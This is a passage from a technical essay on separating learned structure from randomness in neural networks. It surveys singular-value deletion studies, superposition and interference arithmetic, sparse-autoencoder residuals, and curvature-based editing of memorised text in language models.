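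A cruder version of the test adds new noise without removing the old. *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training* (2020) did this to pruned networks early in training and measured how well they learned afterward. After 2,000 steps, the networks tolerated noise as large as the standard deviation of their initial weights. The study also tested other disturbances, such as shuffling weights. The size of a disturbance explained only about half of the variation in the results, and some small changes were unusually harmful. So a network that tolerates random noise can still be sensitive to particular changes of the same size or smaller.

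### Small singular values in transformers

Staats and colleagues divided the singular values of each matrix in the language model Pythia-410M into tenths. They deleted one tenth at a time from every matrix of a given type and measured perplexity, which rises as a model predicts text less well. Deleting the tenth with the largest values raised perplexity substantially for every type of matrix. For the query, key and value matrices, the increase shrank steadily as the deleted values got smaller. Deletions from the attention-output matrices, which look most random, had less effect overall.

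The multilayer perceptrons behaved differently. In both the up-projection, which expands the activations into a wider layer, and the down-projection, which returns them to their original width, deleting the smallest tenth of the singular values did more damage than deleting an intermediate tenth. Shape accounts for part of this. These matrices are four times as long as they are wide, so at initialisation their smallest tenth holds at least 2.5% of the energy, about thirty times the share in a square matrix. But shape can't explain why the smallest values matter more than larger ones in the middle. This is probably because the smallest values' vectors align with the main directions of the input, which makes $v\cdot x$ large. Staats and colleagues suggest that training can lower a singular value in such a matrix to change that direction's weight relative to the others.

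Other transformers also use parts of the spectrum that fall below a noise threshold. Dewage and colleagues deleted singular values below their threshold from the value matrices of LLaMA-3-8B. They removed only 7,013, or about 219 per layer, but the score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, fell from 66.0% to 25.4%, which is close to chance. Deleting 47,676 such values from the output matrices lowered the score by only 5.4 points.

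Deleting outliers did even more damage. Without the 112,458 outliers in its attention matrices, Mistral-7B scored close to chance on three benchmarks. In LLaMA-2-7B, deleting as many singular values below the threshold as there were outliers above it lowered the MMLU score by 12.9 points, but lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, by only 5.0. These figures come from different models, and the deletions match in the number of singular values removed but not in their size. The outliers held about 87% of the energy in Mistral's query matrices, so deleting them would probably have caused serious damage wherever the learned information was.

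### When deletion improves a model

Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) found in *The Truth is in There* that deleting small singular values can make a language model more accurate. Their method, layer-selective rank reduction (LASER), keeps only the largest singular values of one chosen weight matrix. On CounterFact, a set of factual questions, the best reduction raised the accuracy of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, from 13.1% to 24.0% without retraining. Most of the gains came from reducing multilayer perceptron matrices in later layers, while similar reductions in early layers made performance worse.

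The researchers searched over which matrix to change, in which layer, and how much of it to delete. For each task, they chose the best deletion using 20% of the data and measured accuracy on the other 80%. The gain on factual questions is therefore not just luck in choosing the deletion, but it doesn't show the effect of a typical deletion. On HotPotQA, which requires combining several facts, the best deletion barely changed GPT-J's accuracy, from 19.6% to 19.5%.

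The deleted components carried information. Sharma and colleagues took questions that GPT-J answered correctly only after the deletion, and kept only the small components of the matrix. The model then often gave a wrong answer of the right type, such as another language when the question asked for someone's mother tongue, or a common word such as "of". The researchers suggest that a matrix can hold several competing answers, which combine into a generic word. Deleting the small components removes some of this competition, so the model can give the correct answer, especially for facts that are rare in the training data.

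Earlier compression work by Hsu and others found that small singular values were important. Staats and colleagues point out that Hsu's group fine-tuned its models on a task before deleting anything, whereas Sharma's group did not fine-tune at all. To test this explanation, they fine-tuned BERT to answer yes-or-no questions about short passages. When they deleted the smallest singular values before fine-tuning, the final accuracy stayed within the normal variation between runs, but it fell sharply when they deleted the same part of the spectrum after fine-tuning. They conclude that small singular values become important mainly through fine-tuning. They also warn that pruning a model after alignment training could undo that training, though they did not test this.

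Another explanation is that fine-tuning can repair the damage if singular values are deleted before it, but not if they are deleted afterwards. To tell the two explanations apart, an analyst would have to measure the pretrained model immediately after deletion. The Pythia experiment did this for a different model, and the smallest singular values in the multilayer perceptrons already mattered without any fine-tuning. Sharma and colleagues also found that removing singular values from the input matrices of GPT-J's multilayer perceptrons slightly raised its perplexity on its own training data, from 4.8 to 5.0. A simpler way to reconcile the results is that small singular values help predict text in general but sometimes hurt performance on a particular task.

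The experiments now cover all four combinations of appearance and use:

| | The network can do without it | The network needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Looks random | Small singular values in image classifiers trained on clean labels | Frozen random layers; singular values that store memorised labels |
| Shows structure | Small components in GPT-J's later layers, for factual questions | The largest singular values in Pythia; the smallest in its up- and down-projections |

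The evidence in the lower-left cell is the weakest. Sharma and colleagues inferred structure from the answers the deleted components produced and did not test the weights for randomness. The small rise in perplexity also means those components still contributed somewhat to the model's predictions.

### Choosing what to delete first

All of these deletion tests rank directions by singular value, which can be a poor guide to importance. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, studied the matrix that turns a language model's last activations into a score for every possible next token. Let $\delta\ell$ be the list of changes in these scores after a deletion, and let $p$ be the model's original probabilities. Xu compares two measures of the change:

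$$D = \lVert\delta\ell\rVert^2, \qquad F = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{Var}_p(\delta\ell).$$

$D$ counts every token equally. $F$ weights tokens by their probability and approximates how much the prediction changes. Suppose the model gives "cup" and "glass" the same probability of coming next. Raising one word's score by $\varepsilon$ and lowering the other's by $\varepsilon$ gives $D = 2\varepsilon^2$ and $F = \varepsilon^2/2$. Making the same change to two very unlikely words also gives $D = 2\varepsilon^2$, but $F$ is close to zero.

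In ten models with up to 8 billion parameters, Xu deleted the 5%, 10% or 20% of directions with the smallest singular values. This always raised the loss more than deleting the same number of random directions. The smallest directions carry a large share of the difference between the model's two leading candidate tokens, even though the vocabulary as a whole varies little along them. Ranking the directions by their expected $F$ instead avoided most of the problem. Deleting 10% or 20% of directions in that order did less harm than random deletion in all ten models. Directions could also be ranked by loss curvature.

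Compression results give little sign of a large removable bulk in language models. *Advancing SVD-based LLM Compression via Layer-Wise Error Model Search* (2026) tested low-rank compression on five Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Storing a square matrix of width $n$ at rank $k$ takes $2kn$ numbers instead of $n^2$, so keeping 90% of the parameters means deleting 55% of the singular values, and keeping 50% means deleting 75%. The models generally got steadily worse as compression increased from the first level to the second. If they had not been using the deleted directions, performance should have stayed level over at least part of that range.

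### How each test can mislead

Deletion can push activations outside their usual range. Suppose an activation's component along some direction is always between 4.9 and 5.1. It carries almost no information, but later layers have adapted to a value near 5. Setting it to zero gives those layers an input they have never received, and the resulting damage makes the direction look important. Xu reduced this problem by replacing the component with its average over 512 documents, which removes only the variation. Xu notes that the altered activations may still not occur naturally. Xu also swapped the component between documents, so that each replacement was a value the model had produced. In almost every model, the swap moved the prediction towards the other document's prediction more than random changes of the same size did.

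Redundancy causes the opposite error. If two parts of a network do the same job, deleting either one alone is harmless, so testing them separately would suggest that both are unused. This may explain why the residual networks tolerated resets of single blocks but not of all those blocks together. An analyst who plans to discard several parts should therefore delete them all in the same test.

The choice of measure can also hide damage, even within one task. When Sharma and colleagues tested GPT-J on identifying a person's gender from a short biography, the best cut raised accuracy from 70.9% to 97.5%. But the loss worsened from 3.86 to 4.20, so the model chose the right answer more often while giving it less probability on average.

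A failed exchange doesn't prove that the old weights held a pattern, as the MNIST network showed. Whether an exchange succeeds depends on how much detail the analyst puts into the distribution. Guth and colleagues keep the learned covariances, and a distribution fitted more closely could reproduce the original weights almost exactly. The exchange would then succeed without showing that anything was random, so the analyst should count the length of the distribution's description as part of the structure.

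Retraining can rebuild what the analyst deleted. Fine-tuning BERT after deletion, for example, may have restored the lost directions or changed other weights to compensate. Recovery shows that the network can learn to work without the original values, but it may still have been using them before the deletion. Measuring performance after the deletion, both before and after retraining, helps show whether it was. Deleting an equal amount at random from another copy and retraining that copy shows how much damage retraining can repair regardless of what was deleted.

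## How superposition mixes signal and noise

Superposition is another reason part of a network can look random and still matter. Because the stored features share directions, reading one also picks up a little of many others. This interference looks like noise, but it all comes from learned features. On this argument, analysts can't find a boundary between structure and randomness because none exists.

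### The argument, premise by premise

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the fact that a text is in French. The argument has four premises:

1. Features correspond to directions in the activations, and there are more features than dimensions.
2. The directions therefore can't all be perpendicular, so reading one feature picks up part of the others.
3. The contributions of the other active features add up to a value that looks like a random draw.
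4. Features come in all strengths and frequencies, so some are always about as weak as the interference.

If all four conditions hold, no threshold separates features from interference. But superposition alone doesn't rule out a clean split, because a threshold can work when the fourth condition fails. For example, if every active feature had strength 1 and the interference had a typical size of 0.1, readings would cluster around 0 and 1, and a threshold of 0.5 would separate them almost perfectly.

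The evidence for the first premise is strongest in small networks. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated superposition in simple ReLU networks, where features formed regular shapes such as triangles and pentagons. The paper also called it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

### Three features in two dimensions

The triangle shows how a network can tolerate overlapping features. Suppose a layer has two dimensions and stores three features as directions of length 1, each at 120 degrees to the others. To read a feature, the network measures how far the activations extend along its direction. The matrix of overlaps, which *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) calls the interference matrix, is

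$$W^{\mathsf T}W=\begin{pmatrix}1&-\tfrac12&-\tfrac12\\-\tfrac12&1&-\tfrac12\\-\tfrac12&-\tfrac12&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The 1s on the diagonal are each feature's response to itself, and the off-diagonal entries are interference. If only the first feature is active, the readings are 1, −½ and −½. A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so the output is exactly right. If the first two features are both active, their readings fall to ½ each. If all three are active, the activations cancel and every reading is zero. Superposition therefore works best when few features are active together.

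Both singular values of $W$ equal 1.22, so there is no gap or outlier to reveal this arrangement, even though every entry of the matrix helps store a feature. A larger example can pass stricter tests for randomness. If a network stored 10,000 features in random directions of a 1,000-dimensional space, the singular values of the matrix of those directions would closely follow the Marchenko-Pastur law, and an analyst who compared it with random matrices would assign all 10,000 features to the random remainder.

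### Reading a weak feature through interference

In 1,000 dimensions, the overlap of two random directions of length 1 averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{1000}$, or about 0.03. If 10 other features are active at strength 1, a reading of feature $i$ gives

$$a_i + \sum_{j=1}^{10} w_i\cdot w_j,$$

where $a_i$ is the feature's own strength and each $w$ is a feature's direction. The sum has ten independent terms, each with a variance of 1/1000, so the interference has a variance of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.1.

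A more careful arrangement of the directions hardly helps. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, give the variance of the interference as

$$E\,\overline{v^2}\;\frac{r-m}{m(r-1)},$$

where $E$ is the number of active features, $\overline{v^2}$ is their mean squared strength, $r$ is the number of stored features and $m$ is the number of dimensions. The fraction is the smallest average squared overlap that $r$ directions can have. With 10,000 stored features, the best arrangement lowers the standard deviation only from 0.1 to 0.095.

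If the interference has a standard deviation of 0.1, an analyst can't reliably distinguish a feature of strength 0.1 from it on a single input. Suppose the analyst averages the readings over 400 inputs that contain the feature. If the interference is independent across inputs, the standard error of the average is $0.1/\sqrt{400} = 0.005$, and the feature stands out by 20 standard errors. Whether the feature counts as noise or structure therefore depends on the sample size.

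Weaker features need larger samples. To stand out by 5 standard errors, a feature of strength 0.1 needs 25 inputs, one of strength 0.01 needs 2,500, and one of strength 0.001 needs 250,000. For the weakest features, the analyst also has to subtract the average reading on inputs that lack the feature. Because the directions never change, that average is slightly off zero, typically by about 0.003 if there are 10,000 equally common features. The analyst can keep detecting weaker features by collecting more activations, for as long as computing resources allow. The detection limit for singular values, by contrast, is fixed because a trained matrix is a single sample.

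The independence assumption is hard to satisfy because features tend to occur together. A feature for French text, for example, would usually appear alongside features for common French words. If the same ten features accompanied the weak one every time, the interference would be identical on every input and averaging would not reduce it. If such recurring features accounted for half of the interference's variance, the weak feature would stand out by only about 1.4 standard deviations, however many inputs the analyst collected.

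Interference is noise only to an analyst who reads features one at a time. Someone who knew every direction, and which other features were active, could calculate the interference and subtract it exactly. Guo and colleagues point to a classical result on sparse signals, that recovering $k$ active features out of $n$ requires at most on the order of $k\log(n/k)$ dimensions. For 10 active features out of 10,000, that expression is about 69, far below 1,000. In principle, an analyst with the complete list of directions could therefore recover even the weak feature from one input, as long as the activations contained only features. Part of the blur would then come from having an incomplete list and from the computation needed to solve for all the features at once.

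### When a network drops features and when it keeps them all

The kind of superposition determines whether a network has a cutoff between stored and missing features. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) studied this in a small model trained to compress a long list of features into $m$ numbers and then restore the list. Some features occur more often than others. The length of a feature's vector shows how fully the model stores it, and a length near 0 means the model has dropped it.

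In weak superposition, the model stores the most common features and drops the rest. The lengths of the feature directions cluster near 0 and 1, so a threshold of ½ separates the two groups. Almost all of the model's error then comes from the dropped features when they occur in the data. In strong superposition, the model stores every feature, and the error comes from overlaps between their directions. Liu and colleagues moved the model between the two by changing weight decay, a training setting that normally shrinks weights. Strong decay produced weak superposition, while reversing the decay to push each direction towards length 1 produced strong superposition.

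Adding dimensions reduces the error at different rates in the two regimes. Suppose the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature is proportional to $1/i^{1.5}$. In the ideal case without overlaps, doubling the number of dimensions divides the error by about 1.4, because the model can store more features. In strong superposition, doubling the dimensions halves the error, because squared overlaps shrink in proportion to $1/m$. That rate holds for many frequency distributions, as long as no small group of features dominates.

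Features still differ from one another under strong superposition. Liu and colleagues found that the most common features had directions slightly longer than 1 and small overlaps, while rarer ones had shorter directions and sometimes large overlaps. A threshold at length 1 separated the two groups in the small models. But the researchers call this two-group picture oversimplified and suggest that the space a feature occupies may shrink continuously as it becomes rarer. If so, rare features would be partial structure, since the model stores them but can't recover them cleanly.

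Guo and colleagues found that a cut between stored and dropped features can appear even when all features are equally common. They used 10,000 features, with 50 active at a time on average. Narrow models stored some features and dropped others, although nothing distinguished the two groups beforehand. As width increased, the stored group grew until it included every feature, at a width roughly proportional to $\bar E\log(n/\bar E)$, where $\bar E$ is the average number of active features and $n$ is the total. Here that expression is about 265, and the true width also depends on a constant of order 1. The width needed is larger when some features are more common than others.

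The same training procedure can produce a cut at one width and none at another. Even where there is a cut, it separates stored features from missing ones, but it does not separate features from interference. Below the critical width, Guo and colleagues' models still stored more features than they had dimensions, so the stored features interfered with one another.

### Which regime language models are in

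Liu and colleagues looked for signs of strong superposition in four families of language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and took its direction from its vector in the matrix used to score next tokens. These models have vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens but at most several thousand dimensions. Every token had a non-zero vector, and the average squared overlap between the tokens' directions was roughly $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of dimensions, although the measurements were noisy.

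This is good evidence that the models store all their tokens in overlapping directions, but weaker evidence about other features. A language model has to score every token, so it can't easily drop one, but it could ignore an obscure fact or a rare grammatical pattern. Random directions would also have an average squared overlap of $1/m$, so this measurement can't show whether training arranged the directions. Liu and colleagues could check this in the small models, where the overlaps of the well-stored features usually varied less than those of random directions, which suggests a partly ordered arrangement.

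After allowing for a part of the loss that doesn't depend on size, Liu and colleagues also found that the rest of the models' loss fell in proportion to $1/m^{0.91\pm0.04}$, close to the $1/m$ that strong superposition predicts. They derived a similar exponent, 0.88 ± 0.06, from published results for the Chinchilla models. But they also mention an earlier theory that predicts $1/m$ because many parameters do the same job with independent errors, which average out. They consider it less relevant to language models because it applies mainly to networks with more parameters than their task requires. The exponents are therefore consistent with strong superposition but don't establish it.

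### Splitting activations with sparse autoencoders

If features overlap, looking at individual units or singular vectors won't isolate them. Sparse autoencoders try to recover them by writing each activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary:

$$x = \sum_j z_j d_j + b + e.$$

Each $d_j$ is a direction in the dictionary, $z_j$ is its strength on this input, $b$ is a constant and $e$ is the error. Training makes the error small while keeping most of the strengths at zero. Gemma-2-2B, for example, is a language model with 2,304 numbers in each activation vector. A typical dictionary for one of its layers has 73,728 directions, of which perhaps 160 have nonzero strength on any given token.

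This splits the activations into structure, which is the sum, and a remainder, which is the error. The error should be a typical random draw if the split is clean. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested this on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They collected about 247,000 activation vectors, fitted linear predictions of the error to 150,000 of them and checked the predictions on the rest.

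Much of the error was predictable. A linear function of the activation vector explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the autoencoder. A linear function also explained about 80% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length in most layers, though much less in the first and last few. Small and large autoencoders reconstructed mostly the same tokens badly.

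Being able to predict the error from the activation vector doesn't prove that the error has structure, because the error is part of that vector. Suppose the activations were signal plus noise, with noise making up a fifth of the variance in every direction. Even if the autoencoder captured the signal perfectly, a linear prediction would explain a fifth of the variance in the error. If the noise were confined to directions without any signal, it would be completely predictable.

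### What the error contains

Engels and colleagues propose that the error has three sources:

$$e = \text{missing features} + \text{dense part} + \text{introduced error}.$$

Missing features are directions that the network learned but the dictionary lacks. The dense part is anything in the activations that a sum of a few directions can't express, which could be noise or more complicated structure. Introduced error comes from the autoencoder, for example when it gives a feature the wrong strength. Of the three, only the dense part could be randomness in the network itself.

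Engels and colleagues compared the part of the error that a linear function can predict with the part that it can't, to tell these sources apart. The linear part shrank as dictionaries grew, as expected if it contained missing features. In middle layers, the nonlinear part stayed about the same size for a given number of active directions. They suggest that the linear part consists mostly of missing features and the dense part, while the nonlinear part is mostly introduced error.

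They tested this interpretation on artificial activations made from an autoencoder's output. They added noise to the activations to imitate a dense part, or to the reconstruction to imitate introduced error. Their estimates closely matched the amounts of noise added, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.90. The method did not work on sums of randomly chosen directions, so it depends on features being arranged much as they are in the dictionary.

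Engels and colleagues extrapolated to very large dictionaries and found that the total error would level off above the nonlinear part. The gap between the two levels is an estimate of the dense part, and is the closest thing in this work to a measurement of the remainder. But the estimate depends on a fitted curve continuing well beyond the data, and the dense part is not necessarily random.

New autoencoders trained on each part left 54% of the variance unexplained in the linear part and 59% in the nonlinear part, and the directions they found in the linear part were about 5 percentage points more interpretable. These differences fit the proposed interpretation but are too small to establish it. Explaining 41% of the variance in the nonlinear part doesn't show that the nonlinear part contains features, since a large dictionary can also explain some of the variance in pure noise.

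### What happens when the reconstruction replaces the activations

An analyst can also delete the error by replacing the original activations with the reconstruction, then measure the loss. Researchers usually report the result as a percentage of loss recovered, compared with setting the activations to zero. This percentage can make the damage look small. If the loss is normally 2.0, rises to 2.2 with the reconstruction and reaches 10 with zeros, the reconstruction recovers 97.5% of the loss, even though the model's perplexity is 22% higher than normal.

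Engels and colleagues added the linear and nonlinear parts of the error back to the reconstruction separately. Each part restored the loss roughly in proportion to its size, with perhaps slightly more from the linear part. Larger dictionaries fail to reduce the nonlinear part, but it still affects the network's output, so an analyst can't discard it as harmless.

Other researchers have tried an exchange test, replacing the error with a random vector of the same length. Engels and colleagues recount that Wes Gurnee found reconstructions raised the loss more than these random changes did, which suggested that the error pointed in especially important directions. This difference disappeared in later experiments, where each random change pointed from one randomly chosen activation vector to another. Replacing the error with noise that is equal in all directions therefore lowers the loss, but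 replacing it with noise that follows the natural variation of the activations may not.

### Good scores for random networks

The structured part needs testing too, since autoencoders can score well on transformers with random weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* tested Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, it trained autoencoders on the trained network, the same network before training, and copies with weights redrawn at random. The redrawn weights kept the mean and variance of each trained matrix, and some copies kept the trained embeddings.

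To score a direction, a language model described the text that activated it. A language model then used that description to judge which marked tokens activated the direction. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was clearer in smaller models. A control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared scored close to chance, so the method doesn't give high scores indiscriminately.

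The researchers suggest that random layers may make data look sparser, in addition to passing on the regularity of text. In small experiments, an autoencoder could more easily describe data using few active directions after the data had passed through a random two-layer network, even when the data were normally distributed noise. The autoencoder might then be correctly describing a real regularity that training did not create.

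Another measure, how widely each direction's activity was spread over different tokens, did separate the trained networks from the random ones. In trained networks the spread increased in later layers, which suggests more abstract features, while in random networks most directions continued to respond to one token or a few. A good description of a feature therefore isn't enough to attribute it to training. An analyst also needs a comparison with a random network and a measure of what kind of feature it is.

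Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and made part of the autoencoder random instead. In one version, the dictionary directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions. This version explained 79% of the variance in Gemma-2-2B's activations, compared with 85% for an ordinary autoencoder of the same design. It was nearly as good as the ordinary autoencoder, or slightly better, on tests of interpretability, identifying concepts and editing facts.

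The dictionary could still learn a good deal, because a cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees, while two random directions in a space of this size typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. When the random directions were completely fixed, the explained variance fell to 58%, and scores for editing facts fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6. The results show that good scores don't guarantee a correct dictionary, but they don't show that the learned directions are worthless.

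### Whether the network or the tool causes the blur

These problems support one reply to the superposition argument, that the network may divide cleanly into features even if autoencoders fail to find them. Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders on artificial data built from 3,200 known features, which had random directions in 100 dimensions and were active an average of 20 at a time. The data contained no noise, so a perfect autoencoder would have left no remainder.

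By the earlier arithmetic, the interference in these data is about half the strength of a typical feature. On a typical input, more inactive features than active ones would read above 1, so reading features one at a time would fail. When all features were equally common, three of the four autoencoder designs also failed, explaining about 67% of the variance but finding almost none of the features. One of them matched only 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine above 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, keeps only a fixed number of directions active on every input. It recovered 99.9% of the features from the same data.

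Each of the other three designs left a remainder of about 33%, even though a different tool recovered nearly every feature. An analyst using one of those three might have mistaken the remainder for noise or for structure that no dictionary could express. This supports the view that interference can hide a clean division between structure and randomness without destroying it.

The result was weaker when some features were much rarer than others, as they are in language. TopK then recovered 43% of the features and the other three designs recovered 7% to 9%, although all four explained about 71% of the variance. All four found mainly the most common features. The rarest appeared about three times per million inputs, so collecting 400 examples of one would take about 126 million inputs. Some features will be too rare to find at any realistic sample size, and which ones are recovered depends partly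 on how much data the analyst used. The artificial features also occurred independently of one another, which makes recovery easier than in a real network.

Better tools have helped less with real activations. Engels and colleagues kept an existing dictionary and used a slower, more thorough method to choose the active directions for each input. This reduced the unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. They could predict 4% to 14% of the nonlinear part from autoencoders on earlier parts of the network. If the nonlinear error does come from the tool, the cause may be the dictionary itself or the requirement of sparsity, since choosing the active directions more carefully did not remove it.

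Another approach is to train a network that has less superposition to undo. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a transformer that lets only its most active units respond to each input. A language model described what activated each of 100 randomly chosen units, then used the descriptions to predict when they would respond. Its predictions were 86.6% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 60.5% for an ordinary transformer with the same loss and 66.7% for an ordinary one as wide as the sparse network. Most of the improvement therefore came from sparsity rather than extra width.

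The sparse network's individual units are interpretable without a separate autoencoder, which could introduce errors. But its score is of the same general type as those that random transformers achieved with autoencoders, so a sparse transformer with random weights would be a useful comparison. The sparse network was also eight times as wide as the ordinary one with the same loss, as expected if ordinary networks use superposition to save space. Clean structure in a sparse network is therefore weak evidence that an ordinary network has equally clean structure.

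## Measuring structure by degree and at several scales

An analyst who finds no gap between structure and randomness can still report how much structure a network has at each level of strength or detail. The result is a curve or a hierarchy instead of two parts, much as Kolmogorov's structure function gives the best description at each length. Researchers have ordered a network's parts by their effect on the loss, by the tolerance at which they start to matter, by how fine their detail is, and by the computing time a description needs.

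### Ordering weights by loss curvature

Ranking directions by singular value ignores the network's inputs and later layers, but loss curvature accounts for both. If moving the weights a small distance $t$ along some direction raises the loss by $\tfrac12 ct^2$, then $c$ is the curvature in that direction. When $c$ is small, the weights can move along that direction with little effect on the loss.

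Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, used curvature to separate memorised text from general abilities. Earlier work had found high curvature at individual memorised examples, because a slight change in the weights spoils exact recall. Averaging over many examples reverses this. If all of 1,000 examples use one direction, each with a curvature of 1, the average curvature in that direction is 1. If only one memorised example uses another direction, with a curvature of 100, the average there is 0.1, so the direction is nearly flat for the dataset despite being sharp for that example.

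Computing curvature exactly is infeasible, since a matrix with a million weights has a trillion second derivatives. Merullo and colleagues used a standard approximation called K-FAC, which works on one weight matrix $W$ at a time:

1. Run about 20 million tokens of text through the model. Record the activations that enter the matrix and the gradients at its output, which show how the loss responds to small changes there.
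2. Find the perpendicular directions $v_j$ along which the activations vary, with average squared sizes $\alpha_j$. Do the same for the gradients, which gives directions $u_i$ and sizes $\gamma_i$.
3. Write the matrix as a sum of components, $W = \sum_{ij} C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^{\mathsf T}$. The approximate curvature for each component is $\gamma_i\alpha_j$.
4. Keep components in order of curvature, starting with the highest, until they hold a chosen share of the total. Delete the rest.

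Computing the statistics requires no labels and only one forward and backward pass over the text. But to choose which layers to edit, the researchers ran a search using passages they knew the model had memorised.

The ordering by curvature leaves out $C_{ij}$, the amount of each component in the matrix. By the same approximation, deleting a component raises the loss by about $\tfrac12\gamma_i\alpha_j C_{ij}^2$. Deleting a component with curvature 0.01 and $C_{ij}=10$ would therefore raise the loss by about 0.5, while deleting one with curvature 1 and $C_{ij}=0.1$ would raise it by about 0.005. To find which components are safe to delete, an analyst should rank them by this estimated increase. Ranking by curvature alone shows which directions many inputs share.

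### What disappears first

Merullo and colleagues edited OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data. They deleted low-curvature components from two multilayer perceptron matrices in each of three late layers and kept 60% of the curvature. To test recitation, they gave the model 64 tokens of a memorised passage and checked whether it produced the next 48 exactly. Its success rate fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. For memorised historical quotations, which the researchers had not used to tune the edit, it fell to 16.1%. Perplexity on ordinary text rose from 19.0 to 22.8. Other abilities suffered much less:

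| Ability | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Merullo and colleagues call this a mostly smooth decline, and Goodfire's *understanding memorization via loss curvature* describes a spectrum of capabilities. The first four rows form a range, but 50 percentage points separate mathematics from recitation. Some of that gap may come from the scoring. A model with an independent 95% chance of getting each token right would recite only 9% of 48-token passages. Scores relative to the original also make a model look more capable than it is on tasks where it can guess. For example, even a badly damaged model would get about half of true-or-false questions right.

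Differences within fact recall are better evidence for a range. Accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, changed by a few points at most, while accuracy on the rarest, such as a company's chief executive, fell by as much as 78%. The order of rarity is approximate because the researchers took it from a related model with different training data.

The arithmetic failures were oddly specific. In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether the original model had memorised such sums or computes them with a precise mechanism that few inputs use. If it computes them, the flat directions would hold sophisticated structure. Low curvature shows that a component seldom matters for the sampled text, but the component could still have a pattern.

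The researchers also measured the ordering without deleting anything. In layer 22, memorised text activated the flattest half of the directions 23% more strongly than ordinary text did, while ordinary text activated the sharpest tenth 26% more strongly. The relative activation in the bands between them also followed the order of sharpness. Singular vectors didn't separate the two kinds of text this way.

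Editing by singular values, though, worked almost as well as editing by curvature. Deleting small singular values in a single layer of the 7B model cut recitation to 3.0% for training passages and 17.5% for quotations, at a slightly lower perplexity. Curvature had a clearer advantage in a smaller model, which still recited 27.7% of the quotations after the curvature edit, compared with 39.6% after the singular-value edit.

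The curvature edit also did better than a singular-value edit on an image classifier trained with 10% of its labels randomised. Among the images with randomised labels, it cut the share given the memorised label from 81.6% to 3.5%. The classifier then gave the true label for 66.5% of them, compared with 58.9% after the singular-value edit, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow found that memorised labels are stored among singular vectors that look random. Curvature can still be used to locate them because it is calculated from data as well as weights.

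All the percentages in the table come from one edit. An analyst would have to repeat the tests at several thresholds to draw a curve for a particular network. The result would also depend on the sample of text, since a mechanism that isn't needed for any of the 20 million tokens will look flat even if it is important for other text. Merullo and colleagues warn that memorised text may return after further training, and that their estimates for the flattest directions may be numerically unstable.

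An average may also be a poor guide to single examples. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) measured how the loss of image generators curves as the input changes, which is a different quantity. Curvature for training images began to differ from curvature for held-out images at about the step when the model began to memorise. But an individual image's curvature did not indicate how many copies of it the model made.

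### The local learning coefficient

A second measure describes a whole network by how precisely its weights must be set. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted it from singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's statistical theory of models in which many parameter settings give the same function. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of weights near the trained ones whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. As the tolerance $\epsilon$ shrinks, the volume shrinks as

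$$V(\epsilon)\propto\epsilon^{\lambda},$$

sometimes with an extra logarithmic factor. The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. Halving an already small tolerance takes about $\lambda$ more bits to specify the weights.

If the loss rises quadratically in every direction, each weight contributes ½ to the coefficient, so a network with $d$ weights has a coefficient of $d/2$. Real networks can have much lower coefficients, because many combinations of their weights can vary without changing the network's function. For example, the loss $w_1^2w_2^4$ has two weights but a coefficient of only ¼.

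Unlike curvature, the coefficient $\lambda$ doesn't depend on the choice of parameterization. For example, multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 changes the curvature in those directions, but leaves the network's function and $\lambda$ unchanged.

The definition takes the limit of ever smaller tolerances, which can hide what an analyst wants to know. Take two weights $a$ and $b$, each between 0 and 1, with the loss

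$$L(a,b)=a^2+10^{-6}\,b^2.$$

The weights with a loss below $\epsilon$ fill the part of an ellipse that lies inside the unit square. The ellipse extends to $\sqrt\epsilon$ in the $a$ direction and $1000\sqrt\epsilon$ in the $b$ direction. At tolerances well above $10^{-6}$, it reaches far beyond the square in the $b$ direction, so $b$ can take any value and the area is about $\sqrt\epsilon$. The coefficient reads ½. At tolerances of $10^{-6}$ or less, a quarter of the ellipse fits inside the square. Its area is

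$$\frac{\pi}{4}\cdot\sqrt\epsilon\cdot1000\sqrt\epsilon\approx785\,\epsilon,$$

and the coefficient reads 1.

| Tolerance | Area | Bits to specify the weights | Coefficient at this tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-2}$ | 0.10 | 3.3 | 0.50 |
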